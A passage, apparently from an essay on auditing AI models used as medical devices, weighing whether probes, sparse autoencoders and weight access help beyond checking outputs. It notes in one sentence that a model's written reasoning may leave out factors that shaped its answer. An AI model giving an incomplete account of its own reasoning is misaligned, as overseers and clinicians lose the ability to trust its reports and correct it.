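Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that anyone who evaluates a model as a medical device needs to examine its internals as well as its answers. They cite research which found that auditors can't diagnose the cause of a failure from outputs alone. This argument is stronger for open-ended advice, where a hidden bias may leave no trace in the text, than for extraction, where a person can usually check the value against the document. For extraction, access to the internals mainly helps people decide which values to check and find out why an error keeps recurring.

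Much of a model's behavior remains unexplained even with access to its weights, and developers usually don't disclose the training data. A model's written reasoning may leave out factors that affected its answer, whether or not the weights are open. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain certain information, which the model may never use.

Probes and sparse autoencoders also need someone who can save activations from a running model, label examples and repeat the work after each update. A hospital that already struggles to maintain a local server is unlikely to have such a person. The Brussels and Bonn hospitals both run open-weight models, but they judged the output by users' ratings.

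The land-record system is the clearest reported case of routine use, and it relies only on token probabilities, which some proprietary models also provide. No published account appears to describe an institution using probes or sparse autoencoders in everyday extraction work.
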